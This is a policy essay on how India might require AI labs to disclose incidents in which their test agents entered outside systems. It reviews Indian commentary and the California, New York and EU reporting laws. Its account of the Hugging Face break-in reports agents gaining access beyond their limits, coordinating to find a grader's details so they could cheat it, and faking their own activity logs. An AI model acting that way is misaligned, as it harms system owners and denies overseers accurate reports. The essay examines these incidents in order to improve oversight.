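Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee behind the 2025 Guidelines, has since called for measures that go beyond them. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, published on 20 September, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) called for independent checks on AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and tiered access rules, which would presumably limit the most capable models to some users. They praised India's guidelines as thoughtful but said the country still lacked experts whose day job was to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems independently.

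Ravindran and Joshi based their case on the Hugging Face break-in, which they described in much more detail than most Indian coverage. In their account, copies of an unreleased model gained internet access within two weeks during a training run, and administrator access within six. The lab noticed only when the copies crashed a server. It later tested the model on nearly 900 security puzzles, a fifth of which no model had solved before. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during the test, and some 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems in around five days. They were looking for details of the automated grader so that they could cheat it more convincingly. Hugging Face then had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure.

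Ravindran and Joshi were less concerned with whether the agents had "gone rogue" than with why a lab was running so many of them in an environment too weak to hold them. They pointed to investors' funding of frontier AI on the promise of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. They also said that the lab needed about two months and Hugging Face's own disclosure to get a full picture of what had happened. That is a stronger argument for independent checks than for mandatory reporting, because a lab cannot report what it has not yet understood.

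Ravindran has a professional stake in the subject because he heads the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which has the kind of expertise a national system of independent checks would need. His interest in reporting also predates the incidents of 2026, as he co-wrote a discussion paper, *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), a year before the advisory.

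Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing company AiEnsured, wanted a regulator with "actual teeth". In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), published on 23 September, he said it should be able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay the release of an unsafe model, while low-risk uses of AI could stay under voluntary standards. He thought industry bodies could agree on common benchmarks but, without such powers, would mainly help companies coordinate. AiEnsured would probably gain business from compulsory testing.

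Prashant Mali, a Mumbai lawyer who specialises in AI and privacy, came closest to anticipating the Indian cases. In *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, Chatterjee quoted him on 20 September as saying that India might not build frontier models but "can certainly become the victim of one". He argued that regulation should cover what AI can do autonomously as well as what it says. India's binding rules of February 2026 deal with AI-generated content, so the gap is roughly the one he described.

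### Calls for a stronger national safety institute

Some commentators focused more on India's ability to test AI for itself. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion piece published on 1 October, argued that if India waited, other countries would define what AI safety meant for the developing world. According to the government, India already had such an institute, so the headline makes most sense as a complaint that the existing body was too weak or too little known.

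Two weeks earlier, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) had made a similar argument about India's influence. It urged the government to use legislation to shape AI safety in ways that benefit India and set an example for other emerging economies.

A capable institute could tell Indian companies and regulators how a model behaves before they rely on it. It would do less about the kind of breach CERT-In reported, which happened while labs were running their own tests. The institute would have to know about a foreign lab's test to inspect it, and the 2025 Guidelines gave it no power to demand access. But its staff could help CERT-In understand a lab's report and ask for the missing details.

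### An Indian framework instead of the US pact

On 29 September, US President Donald Trump and executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models, dedicated oversight teams, independent external audits and board oversight. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

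Five days later, several Indian industry figures said India should write its own framework and not copy the accord, according to a PTI story in Business Standard, *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). Their reasons differed, and only some had much to do with agents.

Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs the technology trade body Nasscom and runs the AI company Fractal, made the strongest case for binding rules. He described the accord as largely a push for self-policing and called voluntary approaches "necessary but woefully insufficient". He wanted binding rules on matters including transparency and incidents, and cited pharmaceuticals and aviation as industries where competent regulators had improved safety and public trust without stopping innovation. Fractal has to follow whatever rules India adopts, which makes his support for them somewhat more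 credible, but rules aimed at frontier labs might affect it very little.

His remarks also went further than Nasscom's earlier position. In November 2025 the trade body had welcomed the government's Guidelines because they put coordination ahead of control, according to Rediff's *Nasscom*, another PTI story. Devdiscourse's *Nasscom Applauds India's AI Governance Guidelines for Innovation-Centric Approach* listed voluntary measures and "non-punitive" incident systems among the features Nasscom had noted. The incidents of 2026 may have changed minds in the industry, but Velamakanni may also have been speaking partly for himself.

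Soumen Mandal, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thought India could draw on the accord. He wanted an Indian commitment that included testing before deployment, independent audits, reports of serious problems, and named people responsible for AI risks. His proposal resembles a disclosure scheme, but he was describing an industry commitment and did not say who should receive the reports.

Ganesh Gopalan, who runs the Indian AI company Gnani.ai, asked for global frontier models to face the same rules as Indian ones, since the companies compete for the same customers. He has a commercial interest in this, but the principle is reasonable and would support applying a disclosure rule to foreign labs. Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat was more concerned that AI should work reliably in Indian languages and cultural settings, and that companies should not exploit people who know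 little about it. Meeting Khanna's requests would not require a lab to tell an Indian company that its agent had read the company's files.

Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026), an edited version of the same story, reported that many of the experts favoured a mix of voluntary and binding measures. That position leaves open which measures would be binding. Amlan Mohanty's summary of stakeholders' views, on the Centre for Responsible AI's website, describes much the same dispute. People in government, industry and civil society generally accepted the need for self-regulation but disagreed over whether high-risk uses needed binding rules. They also disagreed over whether to classify risk by the model, its application, or both.

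### Putting adoption and development first

CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), published on 1 October, reported analysts' view that India was not yet pushing the AI frontier, so wider adoption and its consequences were more pressing concerns for the country than the frontier labs. The analysts were commenting on calls to slow AI development, and a country could reject a slowdown but still require labs to report breaches.

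The September article that quoted Padmanabhuni also quoted Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, who called India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". He said a blanket AI law could burden startups and global capability centres, the offices multinational companies run in India for technology and other work. He wanted rules to remain voluntary for models and become binding where organisations deploy them, especially in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. As a founder, he may share the startups' interest in light regulation.

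Mangalwedhe would change his answer if an Indian lab began training frontier models or if a system deployed in India caused systemic harm. The October cases fit neither condition well, because foreign labs may have trained the models and the agents were under evaluation. A rule based on his distinction would therefore bind an Indian bank that used AI to assess loans but leave a lab whose test agent opened the bank's records under voluntary standards. He spoke three weeks before the advisory and may have changed his mind since.

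Chatterjee disputed that safety slows adoption. She called it part of the infrastructure AI needs to spread, because failures become more serious as systems become more autonomous. Her argument is plausible for a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system, since one bad incident could put the whole sector off. It applies less directly to the labs' tests, although a company that hears about stray agents may also become more nervous about using its own.

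### Reactions to the advisory

The day after CERT-In published the advisory, Business Standard carried comments from three security firms and a technology services company, mostly about what Indian organisations should do. Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis explained why a valid password sets off no alarm. Ganesh Iyer of Trellix advised businesses that use AI-powered defences to ask for concrete evidence that the tools can spot the misuse of a valid credential and follow activity across systems in real time.

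Sunil Sharma of Sophos recommended treating each AI agent as a separate identity with as little access as possible, keeping logs, separating tests from live systems and rehearsing for an incident at 2 am. Atul Arya of the services company Blackstraw said agents could act freely on low-risk tasks that were easy to undo, but a person should stay involved in anything consequential or irreversible. Their advice was mainly for companies that use agents, though labs could usefully follow much of it too.

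Acronis, Trellix and Sophos all sell security products or services, so they gain when companies decide that their own controls are inadequate. Their advice is still mostly sound and overlaps with CERT-In's. But vendors who sell protection to potential victims will naturally talk about the victims' defences. That they ask nothing of the labs in their published comments shouldn't count as evidence that the labs bear little responsibility.

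On 27 October, Ajay Tyagi and Basu Chandola argued more broadly in Business Standard's *The new rules of cybersecurity* (2026) that India should adapt its existing regulators to AI rather than build a parallel system. They cited the Indian breaches, and their first priority was for sector regulators to require security assessments of AI systems in critical sectors before deployment and after major updates. Their example was the securities regulator, which scores companies' cyber defences on 23 weighted measures and provides for shared security centres to help smaller institutions.

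Tyagi and Chandola's first priority would cover AI systems deployed by Indian banks or power companies, but the labs' test agents came from outside such companies. The shared security centres are more relevant, because small firms that can't afford to monitor their systems overnight might be able to split the cost.

Nasscom does not appear to have issued a statement on the advisory, so its chairman's remarks of 4 October are the best guide to the industry's view. A web search found no response from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, but the group may well have commented, since search indexes can lag by months. It is unclear whether other rights groups or opposition politicians have taken a position. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted voluntary commitments in the United States when they signed the White House accord, but this does not establish what they would accept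 from India.

The delay to the consultation paper makes it harder to judge where anyone stands, because there is no actual proposal to respond to yet. A company can support "incident reporting" in general and later object to a deadline or a fine.

### Who is responsible for the breach?

The argument for holding the lab responsible first starts with CERT-In's finding that the agents exceeded their assigned tasks. A lab decides what its agent should do, whether it can reach the internet and how closely anyone watches it, and the Indian organisations had no say in these decisions. Ravindran and Joshi's account of the Hugging Face break-in also supports this view, because the lab had switched off safeguards to measure the model's full abilities and had no monitoring left that could observe the result.

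A lab could reply that it did not put the passwords on the internet, and that a criminal could have used them to steal the records or lock the company out. On this view, the company was fortunate that the first breach came from a lab that later reported it, assuming no one else had got in earlier.

That reply shows that the organisation was careless, but it doesn't excuse the lab, because leaving files unprotected doesn't give strangers permission to read them. The organisation failed in its duty to protect its customers' data, and the lab failed in a separate duty to keep its agent away from other people's systems, so a patient whose records the agent read could reasonably blame both.

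Preventing breaches at the labs may also be more practical, because a lab that fixes its test environment protects every organisation its agents might have reached. Otherwise, thousands of Indian organisations would each have to find their own exposed keys. But India cannot count on every lab to be careful, and criminals use agents too. Organisations therefore need better controls whatever rule applies to the labs, which is the strongest argument for the security firms' advice.

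It is less certain how much such controls would help them. Tyagi and Chandola described what happened at eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. On 17 October an independent researcher found weak cryptographic keys linked to eight of its certificates, which attackers could have used to impersonate legitimate websites. Independent audits had missed the problem. If a specialist security company can pass its audits with weak keys, a clinic or a small manufacturer will probably miss some of its exposed passwords.

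The same article cited a 2025 survey by the Data Security Council of India and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Nearly 79% of respondents planned to bring AI into their security operations, but only about 8% had fully done so. Many organisations were therefore probably still some way from having the real-time monitoring that the vendors recommended. The other 92% were not necessarily badly protected, since a company can have good security without AI.

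Responsibility for disclosure is easier to assign. Even if the organisation was entirely to blame for the exposed password, only the lab could tell it what had happened.

### Would binding rules protect Indians or discourage the labs?

Velamakanni's comparison with medicines and aircraft supports the general case for binding rules, but it does not fully fit the labs' tests. A drug company needs India's permission to sell a medicine there, so the regulator can withhold approval until the company provides its safety data. A lab that runs a test abroad does not seek India's approval. Padmanabhuni's proposed power to delay a release would give India more influence over a lab that wanted Indian customers, but only if the lab valued those customers enough to accept the delay.

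Mangalwedhe's concern about costs is a good reason to keep a rule narrow. It would make little sense to impose the same reporting system on a frontier lab and a five-person startup that uses the lab's model to answer customer emails. A duty limited to organisations that discover their own agents in someone else's systems would rarely affect the startup. The current rules arguably burden small firms more than labs. Hindustan Times reported that CERT-In's audit guidelines allow no relaxed standards for small firms with high-risk systems, whereas labs are only asked, in the October advisory, to notify their victims.

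Another objection is that strict rules might lead labs to keep their best models out of India. Velamakanni himself wanted to prevent the worst outcomes without denying Indians access to frontier models. The concern is reasonable, since CERT-In would not want to lose its access to Claude Mythos, but there seems to be no evidence that an Indian reporting rule would drive labs away. Telling a company that an agent has entered its database would burden a lab much less than losing a market the size of India.

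If a lab left India, that would not solve the problem for the lab or India. India would have less influence over a lab with no customers there, but Indian organisations would still be exposed to its tests. This is a reason to avoid rules so burdensome that labs would rather leave.

The objection that fines would make labs less candid is harder to answer. The labs reported the Indian cases voluntarily, and a company that expects a fine for every breach it admits may ask its lawyers to decide what counts as one. This is why the "non-punitive" incident systems in the 2025 Guidelines appealed to industry.

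Supporters of a binding rule can answer that the government could penalise a lab for hiding a breach without penalising it for the breach itself. A lab that found a breach would be safer reporting it than keeping quiet. This would remove much of the fear of reporting, although victims could still sue. It would do little to make a reluctant lab look for breaches.

Independent inspection could help with that problem, and is the most useful part of the proposals from Ravindran and Joshi and from Padmanabhuni. An inspector who sampled a lab's logs might discover that nobody was reading them. But a foreign lab's logs are usually abroad, and India would need the lab's agreement or another government's help to examine them.

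## What would a formal disclosure rule have to decide?

A formal disclosure rule would have to define which incidents count, who must report them, how soon and to whom. It would also have to specify what a report must contain, whether a lab that reports candidly gets legal protection, and how the duty would apply to a company with no office in India. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have already answered most of these questions, but mainly for incidents more harmful than the ones CERT-In described. If India copied one of their laws, the rule would probably not cover the breaches that started the debate.

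### The laws India could borrow from

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) uses nearly the same definitions. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law.

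The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for biometric identification or critical infrastructure, and sets deadlines that depend on how severe the harm is. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 55, which matters more to the labs, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

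India also has a domestic model, the discussion paper that Raju and Ravindran published through the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras. It has no legal force, but they designed it for Indian institutions.

California was already adding to its own rules by the autumn of 2026. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His office announced further steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Indian officials who copied the 2025 text of SB 53 might adopt a version that California itself had found too weak.

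### Which incidents should count?

The California Legislature defined four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm. A lab must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or a loss of control over a model if either causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

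The Hugging Face break-in tested this definition in its first year. Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions, and it was hard to show that one break-in with little damage had raised the risk of mass casualties. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research reported later that month that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes it much easier to argue that the models were deceptive, but not that the break-in increased catastrophic risk.

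The Indian cases are further from the threshold. CERT-In reported no injuries, and an agent that logs in with an exposed password hasn't necessarily deceived anyone at the lab.

California's SB 53 can cover incidents during internal testing. Mission Local describes the law as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, but the text excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and it requires every report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Most test breaches fall outside the law because they don't meet its harm threshold. Adding the words "including during testing" to California's definition would therefore not have brought in the Indian cases, in which the agents were under test.

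Arnold and Llerena object that a lab often can't judge deception or catastrophic risk until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to make that investigation possible. They would require labs to report unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures, even before any harm occurs. This would suit a regulator that wants to learn about AI, but India could not easily fine a lab for failing to report unexpected behaviour, because two honest labs could disagree about what was unexpected.

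The EU also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. The definition covers death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A lab whose agent read personal records in France might have to report under the last of these. The same act in India would be harder to fit, because it would count only if the lab had breached an EU obligation towards people in India.

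A separate dispute is whether the EU Act applies to the labs' tests at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October 2026 how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argued that the exemption covered such tests. However, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that enters a working company's server has plainly reached the real world. A lab could argue that the Act defines the phrase more narrowly, as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and that an agent's unplanned entry into a server does not meet that definition.

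The exemption would be a poor defence in a case like the false police tip in Philadelphia, because Anthropic was already selling the model involved. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An official answer may therefore come before India has a rule. India could avoid the argument by stating that its rule covers research and evaluation.

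Raju and Ravindran come much closer to covering the Indian breaches. Their definition of an AI incident includes harm from a system's development as well as its use, and lists unauthorised access, violations of privacy and "unforeseen behaviour". But they would make reporting mandatory only for high-risk or unacceptable systems, and they acknowledge that India has no classification that identifies them. They also want a law requiring providers to disclose incidents involving AI "deployed in India". A lab testing an unreleased agent in California has not deployed it in India, so the lab might not have to disclose a breach that meets their definition of an incident.

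A better trigger for the October cases would be a lab's agent entering a non-public system without the system owner's permission. Staff could usually establish that from the agent's records, without deciding how dangerous the model was. The drawback is over-reporting. An agent that guesses a web address and opens an unpublished press release might meet the test, and CERT-In has little use for an alert about it within six hours.

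India could reduce the problem by asking for two kinds of report. A lab would send an urgent notice if its agent read confidential or personal data, changed or deleted anything, or used a credential that might still work. Lesser cases would go into a periodic summary. The summary has a precedent in SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for many events, and would let companies combine and anonymise some of them. Combined, anonymised reporting would work for an agent that evaded a limit on a browsing tool, but would be a mistake for a stolen password, because the owner needs to know which password to cancel.

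### Who should have to report?

California and New York use the computing power needed to train a model to decide which companies their rules cover. This exempts small firms but doesn't reliably identify which agents can access systems without permission. A model trained with less computing power can still try a password it finds online. Anthropic's false tip came from a Claude Haiku model, one of its smaller models. California's SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

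Both states also fine only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine if they don't. India could use revenue to set the size of a penalty, but it would make little sense for a developer's revenue to determine whether a hospital is told that an agent has read its files.

A rule would be simpler if it placed the duty on whoever ran the agent. This would normally be the lab, but an outside tester or contractor may hold the only useful logs. Raju and Ravindran would make reporting mandatory for developers, deployers and providers, with contracts setting out each party's responsibilities. A breach known to several parties could then produce three reports, or none if each assumes another has reported it. The rule could let one party report for all, but keep each one responsible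 until CERT-In confirms receipt.

A rule would have to decide how to treat universities. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. A simpler disclosure form and a lower penalty would be easier to defend than a full exemption. University researchers have small budgets and rarely train the largest models, but an Indian company whose records an agent reads is no better off because the agent belonged to a university, and sending the company one email takes little work.

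### When should the clock start?

SB 53 gives a lab 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a lab 72 hours from when it decides an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The New York wording is better for India because a lab can't postpone its deadline by leaving the investigation formally open. Both states also require a lab to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

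Raju and Ravindran say that every stage of reporting needs a clear timeline, but they don't set one for a first report. They mention a framework from an organisation called the National Cyber and AI Center that would require notice to CERT-In within six hours, the same limit as in the 2022 Directions.

An invented case makes the differences easier to compare. On day 0, an agent that a foreign lab is testing logs into a Jaipur retailer's database with a password left in public code. It reads customers' names, phone numbers and orders, but changes nothing. Nobody at the retailer notices. At 9 am on day 60, the lab's staff find the intrusion during a review and immediately recognise what happened. They tell the retailer within the hour.

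| Rule | Deadline | Latest day in the invented case | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In Directions, the lab | Six hours from noticing | Day 60, 3 pm | Possibly, but nobody has tested this |
| CERT-In Directions, the retailer | Six hours from learning of it | Day 60, before 4 pm | Yes |
| DPDP Act, the retailer | Notice without delay, fuller report within 72 hours | Day 63 for the fuller report | Only from May 2027 |
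| RAISE Act | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Day 63 | No, the harm threshold is not met, and the Act starts in January 2027 |
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Day 75 | No, the harm threshold is not met |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Normally 15 days at most from becoming aware | Day 75 | No, the agent is not a high-risk system and the incident was outside the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | No fixed day | Probably not, on the harm definition and perhaps the research exemption |
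| Centre for Responsible AI framework | Leaves the deadline to be set | None | No, it is a proposal |

Only Indian deadlines would clearly or possibly bind anyone today, and the retailer's deadline depends on when the lab notifies it. If the lab instead took nine days to write, as Anthropic did in Philadelphia, the retailer would hear on day 69 and could lawfully report to CERT-In that same day.

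All of these periods start after the lab or the retailer learns of the breach, so none of them shortens the first 60 days. Choosing a six-hour limit over a 15-day one would bring the lab's report forward from day 75 to day 60. If India also required labs to check the records of every internet-connected test within a week, the lab would find the intrusion by day 7 and, even with California's 15-day limit, report it by day 22. That is 38 days earlier than under a six-hour limit without the checks.

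A monitoring duty is harder to write than a deadline, because people cannot read every transcript. The rule might instead require a lab to list the outside systems each run contacted, compare them with the systems the task allowed, and have a person review the mismatches. That would probably have caught the Jaipur login, assuming the retailer was not on the approved list. It would work less well for an agent allowed to browse anywhere. In that case, the lab would need to flag logins and any use of credentials the agent found.

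India could instead count the deadline from the breach, for example with an outer limit of 30 days. A lab that never checked its logs would miss the limit, so the rule would press labs to check. But a lab that searched honestly and found a breach on day 31 would already have broken the rule and might be tempted to say nothing, as would the 60-day lab in the example. A duty to check, with a separate deadline once the check finds something, would treat such labs more fairly.

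### Who should the lab tell?

California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law requires the lab to tell the victim. That may be understandable for a law about catastrophes, which victims tend to notice. The Indian victims did not notice the breaches, so a rule that didn't require labs to tell them would defeat much of its purpose.

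The lab should therefore tell CERT-In and the victim at about the same time. Sometimes the lab won't know who the victim is, because an agent's logs may show only the IP address of a rented cloud server. CERT-In could then help find out who was renting it. It could also help when an organisation finds an intruder but doesn't know whose it is. Hugging Face detected and shut down a break-in on its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. If CERT-In had a contact at every major lab, a victim could send it the details, and CERT-In could ask the labs to check their records.

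A rule would have to decide separately whether to make reports public. Full publication might reveal a weakness the victim has not fixed yet, or the lab's trade secrets. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish anonymised totals each year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, an official page of the state emergency office, Cal OES, gives labs a confidential way to submit incident reports.

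Annual totals would have shown how many incidents there were, one of the questions CERT-In left open in October. But they would be too late and too general for people whose data an agent read, who need to hear from the company that held it. Raju and Ravindran would give the public more information through a national database of verified, anonymised incidents, with different levels of access. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts learned a lot from the public details of the Hugging Face case. A sensible compromise would be to keep a report confidential while the victim fixes the weakness, then publish what happened without identifying the victim. Whether to name the lab is harder to decide, since naming labs would punish the ones that report most.

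### What should a report contain?

Both American states require a lab to give only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. In the Jaipur case, the lab could meet most of these requirements by stating in one sentence that a model under test had accessed a retailer's database, but the retailer would still not know which password to replace.

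The first notice to a victim should identify the system, the credential and the times of access, describe the data involved, and state whether the lab has kept a copy. None of this requires the lab to explain why the agent behaved as it did, which may take months.

That explanation could come in a second report. Arnold and Llerena list the questions that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in left unanswered, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, how the company detected the breach and how long it took to respond. They suggest a simple notice followed by a thorough report when rapid reporting would interfere with the repair work. SB 53 lets a lab amend its report but does not require it to. An Indian rule could require the second report, with no penalty for correcting an honest mistake in the first.

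OpenAI's case also shows why an authority needs the power to ask its own questions. The company gave METR and Redwood Research access to investigate, but only for 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked, Mission Local reported. They still found a great deal, but the company under investigation had chosen the dates and excluded the questions most likely to embarrass it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and that public bodies should verify what companies say.

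CERT-In already has the power to demand information, but it cannot obtain records that no longer exist. A disclosure rule could make that power more useful by requiring labs to preserve the relevant transcripts from the day they find a breach. Labs should keep the evidence of what the agent did but remove customers' personal details where they can.

### Should a candid lab get legal protection?

California's SB 53 keeps a lab's report confidential but gives the lab no immunity for the incident. Its duties add to those under other laws, and victims keep their existing rights. New York's RAISE Act works similarly. An Indian lawmaker who wanted to reward labs for disclosing incidents would have to go further than either state.

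The protection could cover fines for the breach but not compensation. If the Jaipur retailer spent money on investigators and on messages to its customers, the lab's honesty is not a good reason to make the retailer bear those costs. The lab can more easily pay them from its insurance or test budget. To keep the protection, a lab might have to report on time, answer follow-up questions and stop using the data. It would lose the protection if it concealed part of the incident or let the same failure happen again after a warning.

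A lab may still worry that its report could become evidence against it under the Information Technology Act. Saini, Prakash and Hickok (2019) found a similar worry when they interviewed Indian security researchers who reported flaws in government systems. Their paper, *Improving the processes for disclosing security vulnerabilities to government entities in India*, concludes that several provisions of the Act could discourage legitimate research even when people act in good faith. The comparison is limited because those researchers were looking for flaws in order to report them, while a lab's agent has already read someone's files. A full amnesty would be generous to the lab, but a promise not to prosecute accidents that it reports promptly would lose India few convictions, because prosecutors would struggle to prove dishonest intent anyway.

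Employees might also come forward. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but it covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

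When victims don't notice a breach, an employee may be the only person able to reveal that the lab has kept quiet. Raju and Ravindran's framework provides for whistleblower reports, but India can do little to stop a Californian company from dismissing an engineer in San Francisco who files one. It could accept anonymous reports and keep sources' names secret, which is weaker than job protection but doesn't depend on an American court.

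### How could the rule reach a lab abroad?

New York's Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. If India adopted similar wording, one could at least argue that an agent working inside a server in Mumbai was operating partly in India. A duty based on the location of the affected system or organisation would be clearer, and it would cover the Jaipur retailer even if a cloud company stored the retailer's database in Singapore.

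India would need more than a well-worded rule to make a foreign lab pay a fine. New York also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must name three contacts for official inquiries, and the state can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file. India could require the same of labs that sell access to their models there. Most of the large labs would file the statement to reach Indian customers.

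A lab with no Indian customers would have no such reason, and India would need help from the government where the lab is based. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list includes no foreign governments. The RAISE Act refers more loosely to "other governmental entities". Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets European authorities share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. India could seek such an agreement, but it would help only with incidents the European authorities knew about.

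Australia has the same problem as India and may become a useful ally. Information Age reported in November 2026 that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI after the Medicare breach, but its government had apparently not yet settled on a reporting duty that India could copy. The two governments could agree on one form and one set of contacts, so that a lab whose agent had entered systems in both countries could prepare a single report. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own. India could similarly accept a foreign report if the lab sent CERT-In a copy and told the Indian victim.

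### CERT-In's workload and the incentive not to look

More reports will help only if someone at CERT-In reads them and acts. Saini and colleagues found in 2019 that researchers often could not tell what had happened to the flaws they reported. One interviewee said of government bodies that "sometimes they don't even read" the reports. CERT-In accepted reports by phone and email, using a static form that people had to download. The agency may have improved since, but a rule with a six-hour deadline would need a channel that worked at night and a person to answer it.

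Raju and Ravindran would have a new independent ombudsman, with full-time analysts, editors and managers, handle AI incidents. They suggest that the database start by collecting incidents and take on regulatory powers later. This arrangement seems sensible for incidents such as biased hiring software or a faulty diagnosis. For an intrusion, a second agency could slow the response, since CERT-In already deals with exposed credentials and hacked servers. CERT-In could receive the urgent notice and pass the details about the AI system to the ombudsman afterwards.

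India could fund extra staff by charging the labs that register to sell there instead of taxpayers. New York will divide the cost of running its system among the large frontier developers in a similar way. A fee that rose with the number of reports would be a bad idea, because labs would pay more for reporting honestly.

The hardest drawback to avoid is that a lab required to report every breach it finds has a reason not to look for them. Arnold and Llerena describe this problem with risk assessments. They argue that if a duty to report arises only from an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. Labs would have a similar reason not to keep logs. In the Jaipur example, a lab that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have had nothing to find or report on day 60.

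SB 53 deals with this only indirectly. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for not following it. But they write the framework themselves, and need only address incidents that meet the high harm threshold. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

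India could require labs to keep records of internet-connected tests for a minimum period and have an outsider check a sample of them. The 180 days in the CERT-In Directions would have been too short for Anthropic's January break-in, so a year would be safer. An auditor in California could examine a lab's records once on behalf of all the countries its agents might have reached, so India wouldn't have to send its own inspectors. India could then require labs to provide a copy of the result before selling to Indian customers.
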